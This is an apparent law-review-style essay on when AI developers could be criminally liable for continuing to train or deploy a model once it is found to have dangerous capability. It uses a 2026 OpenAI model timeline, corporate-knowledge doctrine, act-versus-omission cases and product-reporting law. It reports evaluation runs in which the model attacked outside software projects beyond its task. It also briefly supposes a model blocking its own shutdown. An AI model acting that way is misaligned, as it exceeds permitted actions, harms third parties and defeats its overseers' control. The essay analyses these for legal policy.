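OpenAI's announcements about Astra show how knowledge of a capability can build over several weeks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

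On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" this level of ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion to several days of internal evaluations and to expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls and continued the rest. By August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold.

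On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On September 1, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking functions.

Suppose a proceeding offense had been in force and had used OpenAI's definition of Critical. By September 1 the company plainly knew that the definition was met, because it said so. Whether it knew on August 7 is much less clear. A person can be unable to rule out something she thinks has a 10 percent chance of being true, so that phrase alone doesn't establish that the company was aware of a high probability. It is better evidence of recklessness, since it shows that the company had a serious risk in mind. Prosecutors would want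 the scores and messages behind the August 7 announcement, which might show that some people were already nearly certain.

A court could also settle on a date in between. OpenAI doesn't say when its experts saw the browser attack, but whoever saw it had strong evidence from that day on. Legal knowledge depends on when people became aware of the facts, and a company can't postpone that by waiting to apply a label. If the offense began only with the official designation, the August 28 restart would have been lawful because it came four days earlier. Under that rule, a company might delay a designation to avoid liability, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it did so.

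A law requiring a full stop would have made the September 3 release a crime, along with any training OpenAI continued after it knew about the dangerous capability. If the law had an exception for safeguards, a court would have to examine which protections were in force for each activity on each date. OpenAI would have considerable evidence to offer, including the August pauses, but the illustrative clause would also have required an agency's written approval.

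An agency would have had difficult evidence to weigh. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures cover the model itself, not the filters and monitoring added to it. The system card also reports simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Someone has to set a standard for whether such numbers are good enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the 2025 framework for generally not saying how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

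### Choosing the trigger

A statute could make the duty begin when a model reaches a fixed test score, when an outside evaluator certifies that it has the dangerous capability, when the developer declares that it does, or when the evidence as a whole shows that the company knew.

A fixed score is the easiest to prove. In the fictional case, it would start the duty on day 40, when a checkpoint passed 6 tasks against a threshold of 5. The executive would only have to know the score, because the legislature would already have decided that the score was enough. But tests go out of date quickly. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and introduced three new ones. OpenAI's framework sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, then relies on "holistic judgment" of everything available. A legislature that wanted fixed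 scores would have to let an agency revise them and would need rules for scoring refusals and cheating.

A certificate from an outside evaluator would come on day 43 at the earliest. It would protect executives from their own staff's mistakes and the public from a company's wishful thinking, provided the evaluator was independent. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Apollo had only three days with Astra. If a certificate is to decide when criminal liability begins, evaluators need a legal right to access, enough time and permission to report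 directly to the agency.

The developer's own declaration is excellent proof of knowledge, because a company can hardly deny believing what it has announced. But it is a poor trigger on its own, because the company in the fictional case never declares anything and so its duty would never begin. A developer can also change the definition behind its declaration. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026, as its models approached or reached the thresholds. The revision may well make the framework stricter, but a criminal law shouldn't depend on a definition that the regulated company can edit. Company definitions already have some influence on legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate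 framework that applies parts of its existing one to the requirements of California and the European Union.

Using all the evidence to decide whether a company knew of the danger would catch one that avoided writing anything official while its staff discussed the danger in private messages. It would also give people the least warning of when the duty starts. An engineer's remark that a result "looks bad" might or might not be enough, and the people involved would find out from a jury that already knew what happened afterward.

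The illustrative clause accepts a written determination by either the developer or a registered evaluator. This leaves a gap on day 40, when the company has a score above the threshold but nobody has written a determination. The agency could close the gap by publishing test scores that automatically count as findings, and letting a registered evaluator withdraw mistaken findings. In the worked example, that rule would stop 95 harmless models for every 40 dangerous ones. Stopping the harmless models is tolerable if a retest takes days and the developer can meanwhile continue under approved safeguards. But the crime would then be ignoring an official warning, and the sentence should be lighter than for someone who went ahead while nearly certain of the danger.

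### The engineer, the executive and the company

In a large company, the people who see a test result are often not the people who decide what to do about it. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, test results go into a report for a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which recommends what to do, and senior management makes the final decision. Employees may ask for a summary of the results. A result can therefore be widely known within the company before the person in charge learns of it, if they ever do.

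The American federal rule of respondeat superior attributes an employee's crime to the company if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, trace its use in criminal law to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction over illegal shipping rebates. If an engineer sees the score on day 40 and resumes training the next morning, the rule could attribute both the engineer's knowledge and the engineer's conduct to the company. The company has authority over the model, so it could be guilty even though the engineer, who lacks that authority, is not.

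The case is harder when one engineer saw the score and another ran the training. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) gives prosecutors an argument for combining what the two engineers knew. A customer of the bank repeatedly cashed several checks at once, each too small to require a report to the government but together large enough to require one. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if three employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank, and a federal appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

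Collective knowledge would put the company in the fictional case at risk from day 40, but it is a weak basis for a serious conviction. Combining what different employees knew doesn't show that anyone chose to proceed despite those facts, and that choice is the main moral argument for the offense. The appeals court also had evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In a civil fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let a jury find guilty knowledge by combining what innocent employees separately knew.

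Other rules depend on what senior people did. The Model Penal Code generally requires that the board or a senior manager authorized, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime. Under English law, as Slabe explains, the test is whether the person who acted was a senior manager and did so within the scope of her authority. In the fictional case, either rule would probably move the company's liability from day 40 to day 45 or 47.

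The responsible corporate officer rule can make an executive guilty of a violation he didn't know about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's manager for shipments of adulterated and misbranded drugs that he had not personally handled. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, over rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse. Park had received a letter from the Food and Drug Administration and left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court held that an officer can be convicted for failing to prevent or correct a violation if he had the authority to do so, but that he has a defense if he was powerless.

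Park was fined $250. Courts have occasionally imposed harsher sentences. Two executives of Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs spread salmonella, each received three months in jail, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. These offenses were still misdemeanors. Using the same rule to imprison an AI executive for years would abandon the knowledge requirement for the people who face the heaviest punishment.

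The table applies these rules to the fictional case. It assumes that a score of 5 or more is automatically a qualifying finding, and that training continues without approved safeguards.

| Days | Who learns the result | Could the company be guilty? | Could an individual be guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–42 | Engineers | Yes under respondeat superior, if an engineer who knows keeps training; otherwise only through collective knowledge | No, because the engineers lack authority over the model |
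| 43–44 | The outside evaluator | As before, since an independent evaluator's knowledge is not normally the company's | As before |
| 45–46 | The head of safety | Probably, even under the rules that require a senior manager | The head of safety, if she has the power to stop the run |
| 47 onward | The chief executive | Yes | The chief executive, if she reads the report and lets the training continue |

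The table shows that a chief executive can postpone her liability by arranging to hear bad news late. A duty to maintain a working reporting system would address this better than stretching the definition of knowledge. Slabe points to a precedent in banking, where willfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program is a federal crime. TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea centered on that failure. An AI developer could face a similar charge for willfully failing to get findings to the people with the power to stop a run.

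Even on day 47, the prosecutor can prove only that the report reached the chief executive, who may say that she never opened it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 deals with a similar excuse by making chief executives personally certify their companies' financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false one carries up to 10 years in prison. An AI statute could require the chief executive to sign and date each qualifying finding by a set deadline.

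## Whether continuing is an act or an omission

Training in the fictional case ran until day 60, 13 days after the report reached the chief executive. Nobody had to order this, because the run engineers had started on day 1 would continue until it finished or somebody stopped it. A defense lawyer could argue that the chief executive did nothing after day 47, and criminal law is reluctant to punish people for doing nothing.

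At English common law, a strong adult who watches a child drown in shallow water within easy reach commits no crime unless he already had some responsibility for the child, an example the Court of Appeal used in *R v Evans* (2009). Most American states take the same view. Vermont is one of the exceptions, but its fine for failing to help is at most $100. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a court can convict someone for an omission alone only if the person was physically capable of acting and either the statute defining the crime makes an omission sufficient or another law imposed a duty to act.

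A prosecutor who can show that the defendant knew of the finding has proved most of her case if letting a training run continue is an act. If it is an omission, she must also prove that the defendant had a legal duty to stop the run.

### Sorting what the developer does

Much of what a developer might do after a finding is plainly an act, such as launching a new training run, approving a release or sending the weights to a partner. The company's release on day 75 and its publication of the weights on day 200 are both acts, so the act-or-omission problem doesn't arise for them.

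An automated training run is harder to classify because a prosecutor might not find anything a person did to keep it going, such as restarting it after a hardware failure. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its largest model at the time. Only three needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. At that rate, 13 days of training would include, on average, fewer than one interruption that needed such work.

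A hosted service raises the same question if the dangerous capability is found after launch. The model keeps answering customers, and the company keeps billing them, without anyone deciding again to offer the service. Stored weights are an even harder case, because a stored file does nothing.

The illustrative clause punishes a person who "trains" or "uses" a model, and courts may hesitate to apply those verbs to someone who merely fails to intervene. The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued in a 1991 article that judges should not stretch active verbs in criminal statutes to cover omissions. Under the rule of lenity, American courts also resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute's meaning in the defendant's favor.

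### The car on the policeman's foot

In *Fagan v Commissioner of Metropolitan Police*, English judges had to decide whether a driver who didn't move his car had committed an assault. *Criminal Law (Law Moderations) Preparatory work* (Watson, 2020) reprints the judgments for new law students at Oxford. In August 1967 a London constable, David Morris, told Vincent Fagan to park by the curb and pointed to the exact spot. Fagan drove forward and stopped with a wheel on Morris's left foot. Morris told him to get off. Fagan swore at him, said he could wait, and left the car where it was with the engine off. After several more requests he slowly started the engine and reversed. By the constable's account this took 25 seconds.

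The lower courts convicted Fagan of assaulting a constable, although the second court doubted that he had driven onto the constable's foot on purpose. It was sure only that he had knowingly left the wheel there. Fagan's lawyers argued that the driving ended before he had any guilty intention, and that failing to move the car was an omission.

The appeal judges upheld the conviction by two to one. Justice James distinguished an act that is complete, though its results may continue, from an act that is still going on. Later knowledge can make a continuing act an assault, but not a completed one. He held that Fagan was applying force to the foot the whole time, and that this became criminal once Fagan knew about it and decided to stay. The case of a motorist who accidentally runs someone over and then refuses to help is different, because the collision has already ended.

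Justice Bridge accepted those principles but thought Fagan had committed no assault. In his view, Fagan did "precisely nothing" after the wheel came to rest, and the car stayed on the foot by its own weight.

A training run fits the majority's reasoning in *Fagan* better than the car did. A parked car stays where it is without further action, whereas a run needs the company to keep supplying chips and electricity, and every step changes the weights again. On day 50 the company's computers are still doing what the statute forbids. A hosted service is similar because it produces a new answer to each request. Stored weights look more like the lasting result of a completed act, and *Fagan* doesn't apply to them.

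It is less certain that courts would apply this reasoning to a new statute. A Canadian case discussed in *A Comment on R. v. Miller* (Ziff, 1984) suggests that some would. Four men were sailing a yacht loaded with cannabis resin from Morocco to the United States when it broke down and drifted into Canadian waters. They argued that the importation was involuntary and was complete once they entered those waters. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal replied that importing can continue after the drugs enter the country, and that the guilty mind can arise later. An American court could find these cases persuasive but wouldn't have to follow them.

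### The smoldering mattress

The defendant in *Regina v Miller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1983, was squatting in an empty house. He fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smoldering, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire. A jury convicted him of arson, and he received six months in prison.

The House of Lords upheld the conviction because he had created the danger himself. It didn't matter that he was asleep when the fire started. Once he knew about it, he had a responsibility to do what he could to prevent or limit the damage, even if that meant only calling the fire brigade.

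The Court of Appeal had treated everything Miller did, from lighting the cigarette to leaving the room, as one act. Ziff thinks this stretches the idea of a continuing act too far. The fire was still burning, but Miller was no longer doing anything to it. If a guilty mind could attach to an act for as long as the act's results lasted, the rule that the two must coincide would mean very little. On this view, Miller's crime was his failure to respond to the fire.

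An AI developer that discovers a dangerous capability is in a similar position. It has created a danger without meaning to, and it can contain it. The principle also covers stored weights, since a developer that leaves a dangerous model on a badly protected machine is behaving rather like Miller when he went back to sleep.

But Miller was guilty of arson only because the house burned. He could commit the crime by failing in his responsibility to act, but it still required damage. If the model hasn't hurt anyone by day 60, there is no such damage, and a prosecutor has nothing to charge under *Miller*. The case would matter in a manslaughter prosecution after a death. For the proceeding offense, it is useful as a moral precedent.

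Reasonable steps are enough to meet a duty to act. Ziff describes *Green v Cross* (1910), in which a farmer found a dog caught in a trap he had set for vermin. He visited a neighbor who might have owned the dog, did some chores and then told the police, who freed it about two hours after he had found it. The appeal court ordered a new trial for cruelty. The majority held that the farmer could be guilty for failing to act, though nobody suggested that he had to get bitten freeing the dog. One judge said that whether he had done enough was a question of degree.

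The Court of Appeal extended the duty in *Evans*. Gemma Evans obtained heroin for her 16-year-old half-sister, who injected it and showed signs of an overdose. Evans and their mother put the girl to bed instead of calling for help, because they feared getting into trouble, and she died. The court held that a person who creates *or contributes to* a situation that she knows, or ought reasonably to know, has become life-threatening must normally take reasonable steps to save the other person's life.

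Applied to AI, "contributes to" might include a cloud company that rents out the chips. "Ought reasonably to know" fits manslaughter by gross negligence, the crime in *Evans*, but in a proceeding offense it would be open to the same objection as "reason to know" in the AI Agent Accountability Act.

American law has similar cases but no single rule. In *Commonwealth v. Levesque*, two people accidentally started a fire in a Massachusetts warehouse and didn't report it, and six firefighters died, as Justice Cowin's 2002 opinion recounts. The state's highest court reinstated manslaughter charges that a lower court had dismissed, holding that people who create a life-threatening risk must take reasonable steps to reduce it, according to PastPaperHero's study guide, *Commonwealth v. Levesque*. The court ruled before trial, so it established only that the evidence was good enough to bring charges.

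Federal courts can't invent crimes, and in states that follow the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor charging an omission has to identify a duty "imposed by law." New Jersey's version counts any law intended to protect public safety, and any regulation made under one, as a source of that duty, as Pocket Law's *Requirement of voluntary act; omission as basis of liability* (1978) shows. An AI safety regulation could therefore supply the duty in a New Jersey manslaughter case, though a company's voluntary promise to pause probably couldn't.

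Ziff points out that judge-made duties also have a drawback, because the first defendant could not have learned from the published law that the omission was a crime.

### Keeping the weights

Possession in itself is neither a bodily movement nor an omission, according to the commentary to Hawaii's criminal code in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Voluntary act includes possession* (1972). The code therefore declares it a voluntary act, adopting the Model Penal Code's rule, which gives a person who finds herself in control of something time to give it up. New York's similar rule refers to "physical possession or control" (New York State Senate, *Culpability; definitions of terms*). A developer that keeps its weights on rented machines should count as controlling them.

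This would settle the problem of stored weights, but only if the legislature made possession a crime, which the illustrative clause doesn't do.

A statute that bans knowing possession should also start the period for giving the thing up when the developer learns of the dangerous capability. The Code starts that period when the person knows she controls the thing. A developer knows from the first day that it controls its weights, so on a literal reading the period would have run out long before anyone found the capability, and the developer would be guilty as soon as it learned of the result.

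English law has no general provision of this kind and deals with possession crime by crime. A person can possess a drug while mistaken about what it is, but the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 gives her a defense if she neither knew nor suspected that it was a drug and had no reason to. That approach would put the burden of raising the issue on a developer that didn't know what its model could do. The Code's approach, combined with a knowledge requirement, leaves the burden on the prosecution.

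### Writing the duty into the statute

A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by providing that a failure to stop is enough for liability, as statutes in other areas already do. Under an English offense quoted in the Court of Appeal's *R v Sheikh* (2025), a person can be guilty when another member of her household kills or seriously injures a child or vulnerable adult by an unlawful act. She is guilty if she had frequent contact with the victim, was or ought to have been aware of a significant risk of this, and failed to take the steps reasonably expected of her.

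Planning law is more precise. English authorities can serve a notice that requires a specific step by a deadline, and missing the deadline is an offense. The Estates Gazette reports a 1970s prosecution of this type over a building that was too tall. The planning model is better for a serious crime because the notice specifies what people must do.

One more sentence in paragraph 1 of the illustrative clause would cover the automated run and the hosted service:

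> A person trains or uses a model if the person starts the activity, or has the power to stop it and lets it continue after having a reasonable time to stop it safely.

The prosecution in *Fagan* made a similar suggestion, that the assault began once the driver had had a reasonable time to move.

Stopping isn't the only duty a legislature might impose after a finding.

| Duty | What the developer would do | Main difficulty |
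|---|---|---|
| Halt | Save a checkpoint and stop the run, or take the service offline | The weights still exist, and a thief could take them |
| Secure | Move the weights to isolated machines and restrict access | Evaluators and the agency still need to reach the model |
| Report | Tell the agency about the finding | An executive may be handing over evidence against herself |
| Add safeguards | Filter requests, monitor use or train the model to refuse | Teaching a model to refuse requires more training, which a duty to halt would forbid |
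| Delete | Destroy every copy of the weights | Nobody can repeat the test or study the model afterwards |

A developer can't carry out all five at once, and deletion conflicts most with the others. If the developer deletes the weights on day 47, a prosecutor loses the best evidence of what the model could do. Deleting them to frustrate a federal investigation could also be a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Deletion is also the only step that can't be reversed if the test was wrong. In the earlier example, a duty to delete after one positive result would have required developers to destroy 95 harmless models.

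A duty to report raises its own problem when the person who must report has something to hide. In notes for law students, Oxford University Press asks whether drug dealers can reasonably be expected to summon help for a customer if doing so exposes them to prosecution. One answer it gives is that they could call anonymously. That wouldn't work for a developer, because the agency has to know which model is dangerous.

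In the United States, companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, but individuals do. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a California law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, partly because having an accident isn't necessarily a crime. A proceeding offense has the same advantage over a creation offense, because an executive who reports on day 47 admits no crime. By day 55, her report would reveal eight days of illegal training, so she would have a reason to keep quiet. Lighter sentences for people who report late but voluntarily would reduce that temptation.

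The sensible order is to halt and secure the model immediately, then report within whatever deadline the statute sets. The developer could add safeguards under the agency's conditions and should delete the model only when the agency tells it to. A developer that follows bad instructions from the agency needs protection. The *Model Penal Code* gives some protection to a person who reasonably relies on an official order or permission that later proves invalid, but she must prove this defense on the balance of probabilities.

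### Knowing that the duty exists

Not knowing about a law is usually no defense, but the Supreme Court made an exception for a failure to act. A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone convicted of a serious crime to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. Virginia Lambert, who had a forgery conviction, had lived there for over seven years without registering. The trial court refused to let her prove she didn't know she had to register, fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

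The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four in *Lambert v. California* (1957). Justice Douglas wrote for the majority that Lambert's conduct was "wholly passive" and that nothing about living in a city would prompt people to ask whether they had to register. The Constitution therefore required proof that she knew of the duty, or probably knew, and then failed to comply.

Justice Frankfurter, dissenting in *Lambert*, objected to basing a constitutional rule on the difference between acts and omissions. He pointed out that many valid laws punish people who don't know about them, and predicted that the decision would become "a derelict on the waters of the law." In 1982 the Court acknowledged that its limited use of *Lambert* gave his prediction some support.

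A leading AI developer probably could not rely on *Lambert*. Douglas distinguished the case from laws that regulate business activities and from failures to act in circumstances that should alert people to the consequences. A written report that a model can help make a biological weapon is surely such a circumstance. The decision would be more useful to an amateur who modifies a published model at home without a legal team. The agency could easily give notice by requiring every qualifying finding to come with a page listing what the recipient must now do, and by when.

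### People who cannot stop the run

Because the Code requires physical capability, impossibility is a defense. If a fire destroys the control room, or a hosting company refuses to switch off rented machines, the developer isn't guilty of failing to stop the run while it can't do so. The same would be true if the model blocked the shutdown. Nor is a developer guilty of failing to recall weights that strangers have already downloaded, since it has no way to recall them.

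The impossibility defense should be narrow. Stopping a run may cost millions of dollars, but it is still possible. A developer that can't do everything must still do what it can. Miller told the police he had nothing to put the fire out with, but he could have called the fire brigade. Similarly, a developer locked out of its own machines could warn the hosting company and the agency. If a developer already knew of a finding about the model when it deliberately designed the run so that nobody could stop it, the prosecutor should be able to rely on that decision.

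An impossibility defense doesn't help a junior engineer much, because she may be able to type the command that ends the run. But she lacks permission to do so. The illustrative clause already leaves her out for that reason, and "power to stop it" in the added sentence should likewise mean authority to stop it. If every engineer had to stop a run whenever she believed there was a finding, one mistaken employee could shut down months of work. An engineer might also have to choose between losing her job and facing a criminal charge.

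An engineer who actively keeps the run going could still face prosecution as an accomplice. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court said that a person who actively takes part in a crime, with advance knowledge of the circumstances that make it one, has the intent needed for aiding and abetting. An engineer might fit that description if she has read the finding, knows there are no approved safeguards and repairs the run on her manager's orders. If the legislature wants to exempt her, it should say so in the statute. In return for the exemption, it could require her to pass the finding to someone with authority. It could also protect her from dismissal if that person doesn't act and she goes to the agency. California's SB 53 already protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks.

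### Days 47 to 60

Suppose that on day 47 the chief executive reads the report, understands it and says nothing. The agency has approved no safeguards, and the run continues to its planned end.

The case against the company is fairly strong even under the original clause. Its machines were training its model for its benefit, and in ordinary English it "trained" the model until day 60. *Fagan* supports treating the training as one continuing act, even though the company gained its knowledge partway through. A judge who agreed with Justice Bridge might still say that the act was launching the run on day 1, but that position is hard to defend because the weights were changing every few seconds.

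The chief executive is a separate defendant, and the case against her is weaker. If she approved the run on day 1, a prosecutor can argue that she was still acting through the company's computers, as Fagan acted through his car. If the head of research approved it, the chief executive only failed to interfere. Section 2.07(6) of the Code covers executives in that position. When the law imposes a duty to act on a company, the person with primary responsibility for carrying it out is liable for recklessly failing to do so. But the original clause only forbids training and doesn't expressly order anyone to stop it, so her lawyers could argue that the company had no duty to act.

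The added sentence closes that gap. She had authority to stop the run, she knew of the finding, and saving a checkpoint and shutting down should take hours at most. If she gives the order at noon and the engineers finish by evening, she commits no crime. If she lets the run continue for five days while she seeks a second opinion, she commits the offense, because the evaluators could have repeated their tests on the saved checkpoint. If she orders a stop and the head of research secretly keeps the run going, only he is guilty, at least until she finds out.

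## When the offense is complete

Suppose the chief executive in the fictional case reads the report on day 47, hesitates, and stops the run on day 49. If the offense was complete on day 47, stopping can only reduce her sentence, but if she legally had until day 52 to stop, she has complied with the law.

The limitation period, the time prosecutors have to bring a charge, usually starts when the offense is complete and is generally five years for federal crimes. The point of completion also affects whether two weeks of illegal training is one offense or 14, one for each day. If someone intervenes before the offense is complete, prosecutors can charge at most an attempt.

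### Three rules on one calendar

Under the strictest rule, the offense would be complete at the first training step after a person with authority over the model learned of the finding. A more lenient rule would allow a fixed period, here five days, to check the result and stop. Under the most lenient rule, the offense would not be complete until a release. The table assumes that the head of safety can stop a run, that her knowledge counts as the company's, that the chief executive approves both releases, and that the agency has approved no safeguards.

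| | First training step | Five-day period | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Guilty on day 45 | Guilty after day 50 | Guilty only if she takes part in a release |
| Chief executive | Guilty on day 47 | Guilty after day 52 | Guilty on day 75 |
| Company | Guilty on day 45 | Guilty after day 50 | Guilty on day 75 |
| If training stops on day 49 and the company never releases the model | All three guilty | Nobody guilty | Nobody guilty |

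Under the strictest rule, the offense would be complete at the first change to the model's weights after the dangerous capability is found. Nobody could obey that rule, because a training run changes the weights every few seconds and the chief executive would be guilty before she could order it stopped.

A rule that makes the offense complete only when a developer releases the model is easy to obey, and violations are easy to prove. But it would not cover dangers from internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

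A fixed grace period gives people a chance to comply, but a company could exploit it. If the report had reached the company's leaders on day 56, a five-day period would have let them finish the training. The company could also publish the weights during the period, which nobody could undo. The period should therefore protect only someone who lets an existing run or service continue. Starting a new run, releasing the model or transferring the weights should be an offense immediately.

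The period can also be short. The developer needs time only to stop, because it can retest a saved checkpoint later, so 24 hours would normally be enough. A fixed deadline would give developers clearer warning than the "reasonable time" in the sentence added to paragraph 1 of the illustrative clause.

### The 24-hour rule for dangerous products

American law already sets a short deadline of this kind for consumer products. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, a company must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The same duty applies to an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Commission defines "immediately" in its regulations as within 24 hours.

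If the information isn't clearly reportable, the company may investigate, normally for no more than 10 days. After that, the Commission treats the company as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found. The 24-hour reporting period can start before the investigation ends, as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Under the regulations, companies should not delay a report until they are certain. A company that reports may deny that its product is defective, which makes reporting early less frightening. An AI law could similarly let a developer report a score while disputing what it means.

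The regulations also treat five days as ordinarily the longest reasonable time for information to reach the chief executive or the official responsible for reporting. On the most generous reading, a company that learned something on day 40 could take until day 45 to pass it up, until day 55 to investigate and until day 56 to report. That would be slow for an AI developer whose training run ends on day 60. The developer in the fictional case might not be allowed that long, because a score above the threshold might be clearly reportable from the start.

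Missing the deadline is a crime only if the violation is "knowing and willful." The U.S. Code's *Criminal penalties* section allows up to five years in prison for such a violation, and it makes directors, officers and agents personally liable if they knowingly and willfully authorize, order or carry it out. Before Congress changed the law in 2008, even a deliberate violation was a crime only if the Commission had first sent a notice of noncompliance, and the maximum sentence was one year, according to the older text quoted in Bennett & Bennett's *Criminal Liability Under the CPSIA*. That version resembled the two-step design of the FRONTIER Act, in which the crime is defying an official. The 2008 change removed the notice requirement, so a company's own knowledge could be enough.

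### The Gree dehumidifiers

The first executives to go to trial for breaking this duty were Charley Loh and Simon Chu, part owners of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent company, Gree Zhuhai. Loh was the chief executive and Chu the chief administrative officer. The Gree companies admitted the following chronology in a *Statement of Facts* (2021), which was part of a settlement with prosecutors.

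| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 26, 2012 | Loh sees a video of a burning dehumidifier and emails it to colleagues as "urgent". |
| September 4 | He reports that Gree USA's own tests show the units can catch fire. |
| September 10 | He warns the parent company's chairperson that withholding such information could lead to prosecution. |
| September 19 | At a recorded meeting, a manager from Gree Hong Kong, an affiliate, confirms two defects and proposes delaying a recall for six to nine months to protect sales. |
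| September 21 | Loh writes that Gree USA's officers have decided to report. They don't. |
| November 6 | He receives an independent laboratory's report confirming that the compressors can overheat. |
| Late November | He tells the parent company's side that a lawyer has advised reporting immediately. |
| January 23, 2013 | An insurer suggests a report and a recall. Gree Zhuhai writes that its own tests found no defect, but gives no details. |
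| March 14 | The companies first report to the Commission, without mentioning the defects. |
| September 12 | Gree Zhuhai and the Commission announce a recall of 2.2 million units. |

The companies accepted that they had reportable information by September 19, 2012. They first reported it 176 days later. From September through April, Gree USA sold at least 87,000 more defective units. Consumers eventually reported more than 450 fires.

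The corporate settlement dates to October 2021, according to *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, 2025). Gree Zhuhai and Gree Hong Kong entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges while a company meets agreed conditions. The two companies agreed to a $91 million penalty and to compensate fire victims who hadn't yet been paid. Gree USA pleaded guilty to willfully failing to report, and a court fined it $500,000 in April 2023.

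In November 2023, a jury convicted Loh and Chu of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the Commission, but acquitted both of wire fraud. Prosecutors asked for 10 years in prison for each man. They wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) that Loh had agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months and later received part of more than $6 million in bonuses. The defense asked for probation. Judge Dale Fischer rejected both requests, according to Courthouse News, and on June 16, 2025 sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* records fines of $5,000 for Chu and $12,000 for Loh.

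Both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooley's *Compliance Lessons From 1st Ever Product Safety Sentences* (2025). The court does not appear to have published a decision yet, so the convictions could still be overturned.

The case is a closer precedent for a proceeding offense than that of the peanut company, whose managers received long sentences because of fraud. Loh and Chu went to prison even though the jury acquitted them of wire fraud. But they were convicted of failing to report and of conspiring to deceive the agency, not of continuing to sell. A full report on September 20 would have met the reporting duty even if they had kept selling, at least until a recall.

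Deception also seems to matter in practice. Royal Sovereign, an importer of air conditioners, told the Consumer Product Safety Commission that it knew of two fires when it allegedly knew of at least 16. It received an $8 million criminal fine in April 2026, and Mondaq's *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) attributes the criminal charge to that false figure. Two months later Daikin, which makes air conditioners, settled a late-reporting case for a civil penalty of $8.5 million, according to the Commission's *Daikin Agrees to Pay $8.5 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). Daikin had received more than a dozen reports of fires. Prosecutors apparently do not charge companies as soon as the 24-hour reporting deadline passes. An AI developer might take some comfort from that, but it would be relying on a prosecutor's restraint.

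### A crime that goes on

Loh was indicted in March 2019, about six and a half years after the September meeting. Delays like this are common in corporate cases, and they can exceed the usual five-year limitation period unless something extends or suspends it. One way to give prosecutors longer is to define a continuing offense, which continues until the forbidden conduct or state of affairs ends. The limitation period starts only then.

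American courts are reluctant to read a criminal statute as creating a continuing offense. Robert Toussie turned 18 in June 1959 and had five days to register for the draft. He never did, and a grand jury indicted him in May 1967. The government argued that he had been committing the crime every day since the deadline. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court held, five to three, that the crime was complete when the five days ended, so the five-year limitations period had expired almost three years before the indictment.

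Under *Toussie*, an offense is continuing only if the explicit language of the statute compels that reading or the nature of the crime is such that Congress must have intended it. Under a military draft regulation, the duty to register continued, but the Court held that a regulation alone couldn't extend the limitation period. Congress soon changed the draft law to allow prosecution until a man was 31.

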